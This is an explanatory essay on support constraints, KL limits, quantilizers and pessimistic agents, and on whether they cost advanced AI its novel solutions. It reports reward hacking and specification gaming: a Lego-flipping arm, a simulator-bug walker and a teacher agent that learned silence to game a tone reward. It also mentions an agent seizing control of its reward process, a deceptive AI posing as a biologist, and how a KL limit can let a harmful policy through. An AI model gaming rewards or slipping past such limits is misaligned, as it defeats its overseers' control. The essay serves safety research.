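# Whether keeping advanced AI inside validated regions gives up the novel solutions it is wanted for

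## What a support constraint is and what it rules out

A support constraint is a rule that keeps an optimizer inside, or close to, the part of the world its data describe. The optimizer may be a program that proposes new proteins, a robot controller that learns from old logs, or a language model in its last stage of training. It searches using a world model, which is a learned or written model that predicts the results of an action or design, and the search tends to end where those predictions are too high. Developers already use the constraint widely. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reported that every leading language model of the time was under a version of it. The worry is that the constraint may rule out some of the new drugs, designs and plans people want from advanced AI, because these may lie where there are no data.

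### A fitted curve and its maximum

Suppose a grower wants to know how much fertilizer to use. The true extra yield at dose x is x(6 − x), which rises to 9 at a dose of 3 and falls back to 0 at 6, but she doesn't know this. She has tried doses of 0, 1 and 2, where the true values are 0, 5 and 8, and her readings, which are slightly off, are 0, 4.6 and 8.2. The parabola through those readings is 5.1x − 0.5x². It is close to the true curve across the range she measured, but it peaks at a dose of 5.1, where it predicts an extra yield of 13.0 and the true value is 4.6.

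If the errors had gone the other way, giving readings of 5.4 and 7.8, the parabola would have been 6.9x − 1.5x². That curve peaks at a dose of 2.3 and predicts 7.9 there, while the field yields 8.5. Errors in this direction do less harm because they bend the curve down far from the data, which keeps its peak near the data. Errors that lift the curve far from the data move the peak out to where the error is large.

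The same holds for any model. Let f be the true value and e the model's error, so that the prediction is f + e. Let b be the option with the highest true value and c the option with the highest prediction. Then f(c) + e(c) ≥ f(b) + e(b), which rearranges to e(c) − e(b) ≥ f(b) − f(c). The model must therefore overestimate c relative to b by at least as much as the optimizer loses by choosing c. A wider search includes more candidates that could have a large upward error.

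In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. In the offline setting, the policy learns from a fixed dataset and gathers no new experience. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that an action outside the data can then receive an erroneously high value, a problem known as extrapolation error. A policy that maximizes value will pick that action.

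### Boundary, penalty, pessimism

A support constraint sets a hard limit on which actions a learned policy may take. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is that the learned policy must assign probability zero to any action that has probability zero under the policy that produced the data. The learned policy may still put most of its weight on an action that is rare in the data, if that action looks good enough. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* is stricter and allows only actions whose probability under the data-producing policy exceeds a threshold ε. Some threshold is indispensable for language models, because they give practically every string of text a positive probability and a boundary at zero would exclude almost nothing.

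A penalty subtracts from a policy's score an amount that grows with its distance from a base policy, the trusted or imitated behaviour that the system must stay close to. (Some systems instead set a fixed limit on the distance.) Unlike a support constraint, a penalty depends on how common an action is, so shifting probability onto a rare action adds a lot of distance even when the action is well inside the data. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how this can hold the learned policy to common, bad actions when the data come from a poor policy and good actions are rare in them. It proposes rewarding the total probability that the policy keeps inside the support, regardless of how that probability is distributed.

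Pessimism doesn't need an explicit boundary. The system keeps every model that is plausible given the data, scores each option by the lowest prediction among those models, and picks the option with the highest score. The models' predictions are similar where data are dense, so pessimism makes little difference there, but far from the data they diverge and the lowest prediction drops. A full pessimistic agent can also hand the decision to a human mentor when the predictions differ too much.

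The grower can try all of these. For pessimism, suppose that her instrument is poor enough to leave both of the parabolas above plausible.

| Rule | Dose chosen | Predicted yield | Real yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 5.1 | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| Hard boundary at dose 2 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Penalty of 1 per unit of dose beyond 2 | 4.1 | 12.5 | 7.8 |
| Penalty of 2 per unit of dose beyond 2 | 3.1 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
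| Pessimism over two parabolas | 2.3 | 7.9 | 8.5 |

Every constrained rule beats free search here, but the hard boundary misses a yield of 9 available one unit of dose beyond the last measurement. The heavier penalty obtains nearly all of that yield, but nobody could have chosen its weight without already knowing the true curve. The lighter penalty does worse than the boundary.

### Covered by data, validated by test

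In the example, the grower's data and her trust in the curve end at the same dose. In practice they end at different points, so they need separate terms. The *support* is the set of inputs, actions or situations that the data behind a model cover. The *validated region* is the part of the input space where somebody has tested the model's predictions and found them reliable.

A model can predict poorly even where data are dense. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023), in *Is novelty predictable?*, an essay on protein design with machine learning, describe laboratory tests that measure hundreds of thousands or even millions of protein variants, but only through a proxy. For example, a laboratory may count how many cells survive with an enzyme inside them rather than measure how well the enzyme works. Other factors also affect survival, so a model trained on plenty of this data can still be wrong about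 the enzyme. Conversely, a model built from physical knowledge rather than data should be about equally accurate across the whole space of proteins, and tests might validate it where no training data exist.

Validation is less reliable when an optimizer chooses the new cases. The usual test holds back some data, measures the model's errors on them, and infers that errors on new cases will be similar. That inference requires the new cases to come from the same distribution as the held-back data, but a designer looking for something better deliberately moves away from that distribution. Fannjiang and Listgarten describe a statistical method that corrects for this shift. Its error bars widen as designs get further from the training data, and its guarantee holds only on average over many random draws. A guarantee for one particular protein is impossible without strong assumptions about how sequence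 determines the property being predicted. A region can pass a test on average and still contain a few points where the model's predictions are far too high, and an optimizer that searches the region hard is likely to end at one of them. Staying inside the validated region therefore reduces the problem of the fitted curve but does not remove it.

### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a form of the constraint with a provable limit on harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a human might take in the same position, weighted by how likely the human is to take them. It ranks the actions by estimated value and keeps the best-ranked ones until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. Then it picks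 one of those at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks, it approaches an ordinary maximizer that can choose only among actions with nonzero base probability.

The bound says that for a single choice the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution. The proof is short. The kept actions had a total probability of q and now have a total probability of 1, so each has become 1/q times as likely as before. The dropped actions have become impossible. Hence no action a has a probability above β(a)/q, where β(a) is its base probability. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, with c(a) never below zero. Then

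expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ Σ (β(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · Σ β(a) · c(a),

and the last sum is the expected harm of the base distribution. Choosing from the top 10% thus costs at most 10 times as much harm, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. If a professional in this position causes a disaster once in a million choices, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of the professional's actions causes one at most once in 10,000.

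The scheme is attractive because this guarantee holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. MIRI adds that quantilizing is the best strategy with such a guarantee, which can be shown as follows. If a strategy gives some action more than 1/q times its base probability, it breaks the bound when all the harm comes from that action. Every strategy that is safe against all possible harms must therefore keep each action's probability at or below β(a)/q. Under that cap, a strategy gets the most value by giving the best-ranked actions their maximum probability first.

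The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and where the ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The bound covers only one choice, and over many successive choices the factors can multiply.

The same cap limits both harm and benefit. MIRI gives the example of a system whose task is to reduce cancer rates. One way to do that is to let people die of some other illness first, but a quantilizer will probably not adopt this plan if the base distribution gives it a very low probability. But a real cure might look just as bizarre to the people whose behaviour the base distribution copies, and so have an equally low probability. If that probability is one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will produce the cure at most once in 10,000 attempts, however high its estimated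 value. The announcement says that agents of this type reduce both the benefits and the risks of smarter-than-human systems.

### The price of a rare outcome

Penalties and budgets usually measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a proposed policy π and a base policy β it is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(x) · ln(π(x)/β(x)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and never negative. It is infinite if π gives any probability to something that β rules out, so, as Cohen and colleagues note, an outcome that is impossible under the base policy stays impossible under every policy at a finite distance from it.

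For outcomes that are merely rare, the divergence sets an exact price. Let A be an outcome with base probability p, and suppose that π makes A certain. Let β′ be the base policy restricted to the cases where A happens and rescaled to add up to 1, so that β′(x) = β(x)/p on those cases. Then ln(π(x)/β(x)) = ln(π(x)/β′(x)) + ln(1/p), and averaging over π gives

KL(π‖β) = KL(π‖β′) + ln(1/p).

The first term on the right cannot be negative, so any policy that makes A certain diverges from the base policy by at least ln(1/p) nats. The divergence is exactly ln(1/p) when π equals β′, the base policy changed only so that A always happens. *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) proves the result this way for general probability spaces. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (Kumar and Ré, 2011), which needed the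 result for text recognition, derives it in a few lines from a standard inequality about sums of logarithms.

Making a one-in-a-hundred outcome certain thus requires a distance of 4.6 nats from the base distribution, and a one-in-a-million outcome requires 13.8. Each further factor of ten in rarity adds 2.3 nats. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows any outcome with a base probability of at least about one in 22,000 (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026) to be made certain, and a limit of 20 nats lowers that threshold to about one in 485 million. A quantilizer restricts the base distribution to its top fraction q, so its distance from the base is at most ln(1/q).

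Certainty is a lot to ask, and a system that only wants a fair chance at a rare outcome pays much less. Raising an outcome from probability p to probability r costs at least

r · ln(r/p) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) nats.

By this formula, giving a one-in-a-million outcome a 10% chance requires a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats, and giving it a 50% chance requires about 6.2. A limit of 10 nats allows the probability to rise to about 76%. A quantilizer with the same divergence, which has q at one in 22,026, can raise it only to about 2.2%. At the same divergence, a KL limit therefore allows a much larger increase in the probability of any single rare outcome, whether it is a disaster or a discovery.

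A budget in nats also corresponds roughly to a number of samples. Best-of-n sampling, a simple way to improve on a base policy, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Papers commonly give its distance from the base policy as ln n − (n − 1)/n, so 10 nats corresponds to about 60,000 samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is not exact. If the base policy can give only two answers, each with probability one half, sampling can move it at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

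All these figures depend on the base policy as the system has learned it, which may differ a good deal from the behaviour it was meant to copy. Cohen and colleagues showed this with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher, rewarded it when a simulated student's replies had a positive tone, and let it diverge from the base policy by a total of either 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then stayed silent too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the agent pursued the same policy with moderate success. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, and continued silence added very little after that.

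The authors doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives a student empty replies. If they are right, the agent had moved more than 10 nats away from the people who wrote the training text while staying within 10 nats of the model that imitates them. Their explanation is that a good imitator in an unfamiliar situation cannot rule out simple behaviour, even behaviour that no demonstrator would show. This is a danger, as they say, but it also suggests that some useful behaviour no demonstrator ever showed may be within reach of an agent that stays close to the imitator, provided the behaviour is simple. The experiment did not test this.

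### Which kind of novelty

Rarity under a base policy is one way to measure how new something is, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone would care. Fannjiang and Listgarten sort protein designers' aims by what the designers want to be new. Some want a new *sequence*, such as an enzyme that does a familiar job with a different string of amino acids, perhaps to get around a patent or to provide a new starting point for laboratory evolution. Others want a new *structure*, such as a scaffold that holds a working site in place. The hardest aim is a new *property value*, such as fluorescence brighter than any measured so far in a protein. This also requires a new sequence and probably a new structure.

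The constraint conflicts with the goal of finding property values that nobody has observed. To find them, a design algorithm must consider sequences away from the training data, where the two authors point out that any learned model is least trustworthy. Still, a record result can come from inside the support, because the support limits inputs, not outputs. If the grower had measured doses of 0, 2 and 4, her true yields would have been 0, 8 and 8, and the best yield, 9, would have come from a dose between 2 and 4.

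Fannjiang and Listgarten also treat novelty as a matter of degree. A protein that melts at a temperature one degree higher is barely new. At the other extreme is *radical novelty*, a fundamentally different outcome rather than an improvement on a known one, such as a protein that catalyses a reaction totally unlike any that known proteins catalyse. In 2023 they judged that machine-learning design might already be close to reliable for less radical aims, but they called radical novelty "much more elusive". The formula ln(1/p) is of limited help for radical novelty because it needs a base probability, and nobody can say beforehand whether p is one in a million, far smaller, or zero for an outcome different in kind from everything on record.

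## The case that the constraint gives up the solutions people want

### A cure is an unlikely event

Curing cancer requires doing something unlikely, so a system limited to likely actions will probably fail at it. Critics who raise this objection to quantilizers accept the method for modest jobs such as stacking blocks, where any of the best 1% of human actions is good enough and a robot loses nothing by ignoring stranger ones. They object to using it for cancer research or for supervising the training of a superhuman AI, where the best 1% of ordinary attempts still fail.

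*Quantilizers and Generative Models* applies the argument to a language model. Suppose a user asks the model to write down how a good person would carry out some task. A single answer will be about as capable as a random good person, so the system is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry. The user can ask for an extremely capable person instead, which brings the answers up to the best human level but also raises the odds of harm. For example, the model might play a biologist whose beneficial invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier. Or the user can draw many answers and keep the best. The model may then play a biologist having the best insight of their life, a biologist more capable than anyone alive, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a capable biologist. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model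 to the extent that it is more powerful. One commenter defends quantilizers as safer than other kinds of system on tasks that need little filtering, but that defence doesn't extend to work on cancer, which presumably needs a lot.

An unlikely result may not require unlikely actions. A research programme consists mostly of ordinary actions, such as ordering a reagent or repeating a measurement, and perhaps only the whole sequence is improbable. Suppose a system takes 100 actions in a row, each drawn from the best 1% of what a human might do at that point. Each action can be up to 100 times as likely as under the base policy, so the whole sequence can be up to 10²⁰⁰ times as likely, a divergence of up to 460 nats. Such a system can end up very far from anything people do, and the critics grant that this might be useful. But the bound on harm for the sequence grows by the same factor, which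 makes it too loose to guarantee anything. The cancer argument is therefore strong against a limit on the whole plan. A limit on each step may leave the cure within reach, but it loses the guarantee that the builders wanted from the constraint.

### The novelty dilemma

Fannjiang and Listgarten reach the same difficulty by asking when to trust a model's predictions. They write that a designer who trusts a learned model too far from its training data will probably design "rubbish", but that "if one does not extrapolate, one cannot find novelty".

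A protein designer quickly moves beyond the available data as the number of changes to a protein grows. A protein 100 amino acids long has 1,900 variants that differ from it at one position, since any of 19 other amino acids can go in each place. About 1.8 million variants differ at two positions, and about 10²⁶ differ at ten. A laboratory that measures a million variants can test all of those with one change and over half of those with two, but practically none of those with ten. If the desired property appears only when ten particular changes occur together, the data contain no example of it.

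When people will use a model on unfamiliar cases, statisticians can give more weight to the training examples that most resemble those cases. A protein designer can't do this directly, because nobody knows which proteins the search will propose until it has run, and the search can't run without the model. Fannjiang and Listgarten call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma. Retraining the model after each step of the search may help, but the weighting also leaves the model with less data to learn from. If only 10 of 1,000 measured proteins resemble the new designs, a model that gives those 10 nearly all the weight learns from little more than 10 examples, so the correction gets weaker as the designs get more novel.

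The two authors think knowledge from outside the training data can partly solve this problem. There is evidence, for instance, that a protein's properties depend mainly on the separate effects of individual amino acids, and that interactions among several of them are sparse. Where this holds, a model can predict the properties of a protein that nobody has made, with ten changes, by adding up effects that a laboratory has measured one at a time. But how well it holds varies by property, and in practice no designer has the true causal model.

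The dilemma also doesn't apply to every novel solution. A protein with a record property value may differ from a measured one at a single position, and the model may still predict its value well. Designers lose the most from the constraint when a valuable protein is many changes away from any measured one and those changes interact. Measurements are needed to find out how often that happens.

### Conservative concepts and conservative plans

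Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has described a kind of support constraint for an AI's concepts and plans. His entry *Conservative concept boundary*, on the reference site Arbital, begins with a guessing game. Someone has in mind a category of numbers that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. The simplest category that fits is the odd numbers, which also include −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. A conservative learner looks for a rule that is still simple but admits as little as possible, such as the prime numbers from 3 to 19. (A list of the four known members would be narrower, but it isn't a simple rule, and the learner could never produce a new example from it.) If the person was thinking of all the odd numbers, this learner will never offer 9, 15 or any of the infinitely many correct answers above 19.

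Yudkowsky then asks how an AI shown five burritos and five other things could learn to make a burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the ten contains poison, the simplest rule that separates the two groups may allow poison, and nobody can list every poison in advance. A narrow rule that stays close to the five wholesome burritos would exclude even the poisons nobody thought of. A conservative planner similarly stays close to methods it has seen. It buys ingredients and cooks them instead of building nanomachines to assemble the burrito. If it has watched human players move around in a game and has to get a box to the end of a room, it stays on the ground even if it is given the ability to fly. If its goal is to make people smile, it may give them an existing drug, such as heroin, but it won't invent a new one.

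That last example plainly shows what the constraint gives up, since new drugs are among the things people most want from AI. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate the size of the loss. He writes that the point "isn't to cripple the AI's abilities" but to stop steps such as taking stars apart for raw material from happening automatically, and he offers conservatism as one component among others for an AI with limited tasks. When an unusual plan is better in other important ways, the system could flag the unusual steps and ask its user to check them. This would recover the new drug only if the user can judge it, and he concedes that it has the standard problems of user checking. He also warns that a strong enough search may find a dangerous plan that still counts as conservative, in which case people would lose the novel solutions without getting the safety.

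A milder rule, from Yudkowsky's fiction, appears in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. If there is any way to solve a problem with an ordinary banana, the system should use that rather than a superbanana genetically engineered for the purpose. As worded, the rule may give up some quality or convenience, but it doesn't forbid the superbanana when no ordinary banana will work. *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* explains that such principles are for a bounded system that carries out a single task, or class of tasks, without destroying the world.

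Yudkowsky's wider argument about AI makes the loss look much greater. He expects some careless developer to destroy the world eventually unless somebody first uses an AI system for an act big enough to prevent it. He thinks the simplest way to plan such a large-scale change is a search that forecasts consequences, looks for obstacles and finds routes around them, and that plans made without this kind of reasoning soon go wrong. No human has yet produced a plan that would work, so a base policy learned from people would presumably give one almost no probability. If he is right, a constrained system is worst at the tasks that matter most. But the argument depends on the premise that the world needs one decisive act. Somebody who rejects that premise has much less reason to mind a system that does many smaller useful things.

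### Exploits and inventions

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) report in *Specification gaming* that they collected around 60 cases in which an AI system satisfied the letter of its objective without doing what its designers wanted. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by turning the red block upside down, which is easier than stacking it. In another, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. This worked because of a bug in the simulator, which was a written world model.

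Krakovna and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, trace these exploits to the same ingenuity that produces welcome surprises. An algorithm searches for whatever scores highest, so a surprising result may be an invention if its designers specified the task correctly and an exploit if they didn't. The group places both on one spectrum and writes that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". They add that a better algorithm may find intricate solutions that a poorer one would miss, so correct specification may matter more as algorithms improve.

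Their post suggests an argument against support constraints, though it doesn't discuss them. A support constraint filters solutions by how unusual they are, which doesn't show whether the task was the right one. Suppose a search turns up 10 inventions and 40 exploits, and the constraint removes nine tenths of each, leaving one invention and four exploits. Nine inventions are lost, and 80% of the remaining solutions are still exploits. The total harm has fallen, but the builders could have achieved the same reduction by using the unconstrained system a tenth as often.

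This conclusion holds only if inventions and exploits are equally unusual, and they may not be. If the constraint removed 39 of the 40 exploits but only 5 of the 10 inventions, five inventions and one exploit would remain, a result most builders would welcome. Exploits can also be less unusual than inventions. An arm that moves at random will probably tip a block over more often than it stacks one, so the Lego exploit is more ordinary than stacking when the base policy is random movement, though not when it is human demonstrations. The collection of 60 cases can't show which pattern is more common, because it has no matching count of inventions.

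### Move 37

Krakovna and colleagues take their example of a welcome surprise from AlphaGo, the DeepMind Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Google estimated from its data that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the program's 37th move in the second game. DeepMind describes the move as pivotal and says it upended centuries of traditional wisdom. Google concluded that in other fields, similar technology could find solutions that people don't necessarily see.

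Making such a move certain takes ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats. With human play as the base policy and a limit of 10 nats for the whole game, AlphaGo could have played it and had 0.8 nats left for its other moves. An even chance of playing it would have taken 3.9 nats. A player who made 100 moves this rare would need 921 nats.

Ordinary moves can use up more of the limit than brilliant ones, though. Suppose a program makes 100 moves in a game and always chooses one that a human would choose 30% of the time. No single move would be surprising, and each adds only 1.2 nats of divergence from human play, but the total for the game is 120. A limit of 10 nats, spread evenly, allows 0.1 nats a move, which is enough to make a move certain only if a human would play it about 90% of the time. A limit on the whole game could therefore allow a strong program one famous surprise but not steady, unremarkable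 improvements on human play.

Move 37 shows that an excellent choice can be rare in human behaviour. Its probability of one in 10,000 was above zero, so it was within the support of human play, but a support constraint with its threshold at one in 1,000 would have forbidden it. Lee Sedol went on to win the fourth game after playing move 78, to which Google gave the same probability, so the constraint would have forbidden that move too.

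The move's rarity didn't help identify it, either. More than 300 of the board's 361 points were empty at that stage, and a human player seriously considers only a few. Many of the other moves must also have been very unlikely, and most of those were probably bad. AlphaGo needed a good estimate of each move's value to distinguish its choice from them.

Go is also an easy case for free search. Its rules are exact, so a program can compute the position that follows from any move, and the final score settles who won. AlphaGo could evaluate a position wrongly, but its model of the rules was correct. A drug designer's model can be wrong about how the body works, and a support constraint exists to guard against such errors. The match is good evidence that human habit is a poor limit where the world model is exact, and Go programs that learned without any human games better show how much is lost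 under that limit. The match is weak evidence about medicine, where a search that strayed as far from normal practice would depend on untested predictions.

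## The case that the lost performance is worth giving up

In fields less exact than Go, an untested prediction can be badly wrong, and some mistakes are permanent. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls Castle Bravo, a 1954 US thermonuclear test on Bikini Atoll. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout seriously irradiated more than a thousand people and killed others, though the number of deaths is disputed. The case for keeping AI inside validated regions rests on errors like this one. If the harm from one first attempt can outweigh the good from many ordinary successes, a system that achieves less but doesn't make such attempts on its own may be better.

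### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealized agent with unlimited computing power. The agent assigns a probability to each of a large collection of world models and updates those probabilities as it sees the results of actions. At each step it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a chosen share s. It then picks the policy whose worst expected reward among those models is highest.

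Suppose such an agent runs a greenhouse and can use either the usual fertilizer or a new one. It has three world models, which predict these rewards on a scale from 0 to 1:

| World model | Probability | Usual fertilizer | New fertilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 37% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 3% | 0.6 | 0 |

When s is 95%, the agent keeps only A and B. The new fertilizer's worst case is then 0.7, so the agent uses it. When s is 98%, the agent must also keep C, in which the new fertilizer kills the crop, so the agent stays with the usual one.

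An agent like this would rarely explore, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. Before acting, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the agent's worst-case figure by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever every option has a worst case of zero. Say the 98% agent draws model A and a mentor who would use the new fertilizer. The mentor's figure is 0.9 and the agent's is 0.6, so if the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent has a 15% chance of deferring. If the mentor then uses the new fertilizer and the crop survives, model C drops out and the agent can use the new fertilizer itself.

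Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. Their other main theorem, Probably Respecting Precedent, covers any event that has never happened and that a program can recognize within set limits of time and memory. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause such an event unless the mentor has caused it first. Nobody needs to describe the event to the agent or know that it would be bad.

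The proof relies on a pessimistic copy of the true world model. The copy makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever, so no observation made before the event can count against it. As long as the agent keeps the copy among its plausible models, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks. If the copy has prior probability w, the chance that the agent ever causes the event on its own is at most (1 − s)/w. If w is one in a million, guaranteeing a chance of at most 1% requires s to be at least 99.999999%.

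These results concern an agent that can be run only if its collection of models is very simple, and they guarantee that it will match its mentor eventually, but not by any particular time. Cohen and Hutter know of only one stronger performance guarantee for agents in such general environments, which is that the agent will eventually act optimally. They report a proof that an agent with this guarantee cannot behave safely, presumably because it can be sure of finding the best option only by trying the others, including those that can't be undone. If that is right, an agent that starts out ignorant and has to stay safe must give up some performance.

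### Unprecedented good events

The precedent theorem rules out unprecedented good events, such as the first cure for Alzheimer's disease, as well as bad ones. A model in which all reward stops once somebody has been cured is about as simple as one in which it stops after an explosion, and the agent cannot refute either beforehand. Cohen and Hutter write that the purpose of pessimism is "to discourage novelty". One of their corollaries, "Change is useless", is that an unprecedented event will probably have no value to the agent as a means to its goal. The cure can still happen if the mentor takes the decisive step.

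Pessimism is likely to rule out radical novelty before ordinary novelty, because its effect depends on how specifically an event has to be described to count as new. Every action is unprecedented in enough detail, since nobody has ever watered this plant at this exact minute. But a more complicated event normally gives the pessimistic copy a lower prior probability w, and the theorem gives no guarantee once w is below 1 − s. A moderately pessimistic agent would therefore avoid new kinds of event that have short descriptions, but might still do things that are new only in their details. If its mentor is a chemist who often makes new compounds, making a new compound already has a precedent, and the agent might make others. As s approaches 100%, the agent would avoid making even one particular new compound.

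An agent can also improve on its mentor without doing anything new. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns one half, so the mentor averages 0.75. At every level of pessimism, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. From an informal argument, Cohen and Hutter expect an agent to outperform a human mentor modestly too. The gain should depend on how often people overlook patterns in their own observations that are 99% likely to be real, and Cohen and Hutter hesitantly answer "very often". Even a modest gain could be valuable. A system that noticed in hospital records that a common drug also protects against a second disease would have made a useful discovery without taking any unprecedented action.

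### A limit that may cost performance without buying safety

Cohen and colleagues accept the loss in their 2024 paper. They offer a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and say they have "no roadmap to A+ performance". Part of their reason is that a reward is a stand-in for what people want, so some of the lost performance may be worthless. They cite experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which the true reward rose and then fell, roughly along a parabola, as a system optimizing a proxy reward moved away from its base policy. In the extreme case, an agent may secure the highest possible reward by taking control of the process that sets it.

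This argument supports a constraint only if the constraint works, and the usual one may not. Developers limit an agent's KL divergence from a model that imitates trusted people, which doesn't necessarily limit its divergence from the people themselves. Suppose the people never press a certain button, but the imitator is unsure of this and gives pressing it a probability of 0.5%. The people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.005 nats. An agent that matches the imitator, pressing the button 0.5% of the time, has zero divergence from it, but the agent's divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes does what they never do.

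The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the people's behaviour and gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs. When something happens that never happened in its data, this imitator assigns some probability to the people switching to a simple new behaviour, such as pursuing the reward by the best available means. If it takes 20 bits to describe the event, the reward and a few other details, the probability of the switch must be about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million. An agent that makes the switch with certainty then adds ln(1/p), or about 14 nats, to its divergence from the imitator. Real descriptions would probably be longer, and each extra bit would add 0.7 nats, but this increase happens only once, however long the agent goes on acting. By the theorem, unless the limit on the agent's total divergence is fairly tight, it allows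 a policy with nearly the highest possible reward, no matter how well the people behaved.

More training data barely helps. As the data grow, the simplest event that has not yet occurred becomes more complex, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving car companies, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

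Such a limit could therefore block useful behavior while allowing harmful behavior. A program that plays Go slightly better than people on every move steadily uses up its budget, as calculated earlier, but a single switch to a simple, harmful policy might fit within the same budget.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument in the experiment with the silent teacher. They had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of conversations from the base model and from the agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

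| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% to 15.3% | 71.0% to 29.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% to 11.3% | 96.0% to 4.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% to 17.7% | 85.7% to 14.3% |

A larger divergence budget led to more reward but worse teaching. When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though there were fewer nats for each token (a word or part of a word). Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

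The reward in this experiment was deliberately crude, so the results can't show how much performance a limit would take away if the reward were good. They come from three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the team discarded because the agent had learned too little. The team also says its base model and training were too weak to show the full failure the theorem describes. With these caveats, the table supports the claim that a system can give up reward and lose nothing that people value.

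### Asking when in doubt

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps every plausible model of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. If the true model is among those it keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. An agent then diverges from the people no more than it diverges from the imitator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the people. The rule becomes "Don't do anything I might never do", whereas before it ruled out only what the people are known never to do.

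These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and they can all be zero, so the agent sometimes asks for help instead of acting. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cube of the asking probability, summed over all time, is finite for such an imitator. That still allows many requests. For example, the asking probability could fall slightly faster than one over the cube root of the number of steps. The agent would then make up to about 15,000 requests in the first million steps, and would still be asking on nearly 1% of steps at the end.

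Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator, even approximately, for a large model. An ensemble of ordinary models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the plausible explanations. The remedy also gives up more novelty than an ordinary KL limit does, because it rules out any behaviour that no demonstrator would show, whether useful or harmful. The agent can still choose among behaviours the demonstrators might have shown, and do so with more skill and consistency than they would.

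### Tools instead of agents

Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised 2025) makes a similar argument about which AI systems people should build at all. He wants to "close the gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. According to the essay's website, nobody should build such systems until people can guarantee that they are secure. In the meantime, developers would build what he calls Tool AI, which has at most two of the three properties to a high degree.

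A ban on AGI restricts kinds of system rather than regions of data. *Keep the Future Human* counts AlphaGo, which is highly capable but narrow, among the acceptable systems in *Engineering the future*, its chapter on what to build instead. AlphaGo found move 37 by searching well beyond human habit, so such a ban could leave room for inventions that a strict support constraint would exclude. But it would leave the original problem in place, because a narrow program that designs drugs can exploit the errors in its model just as a general one can.

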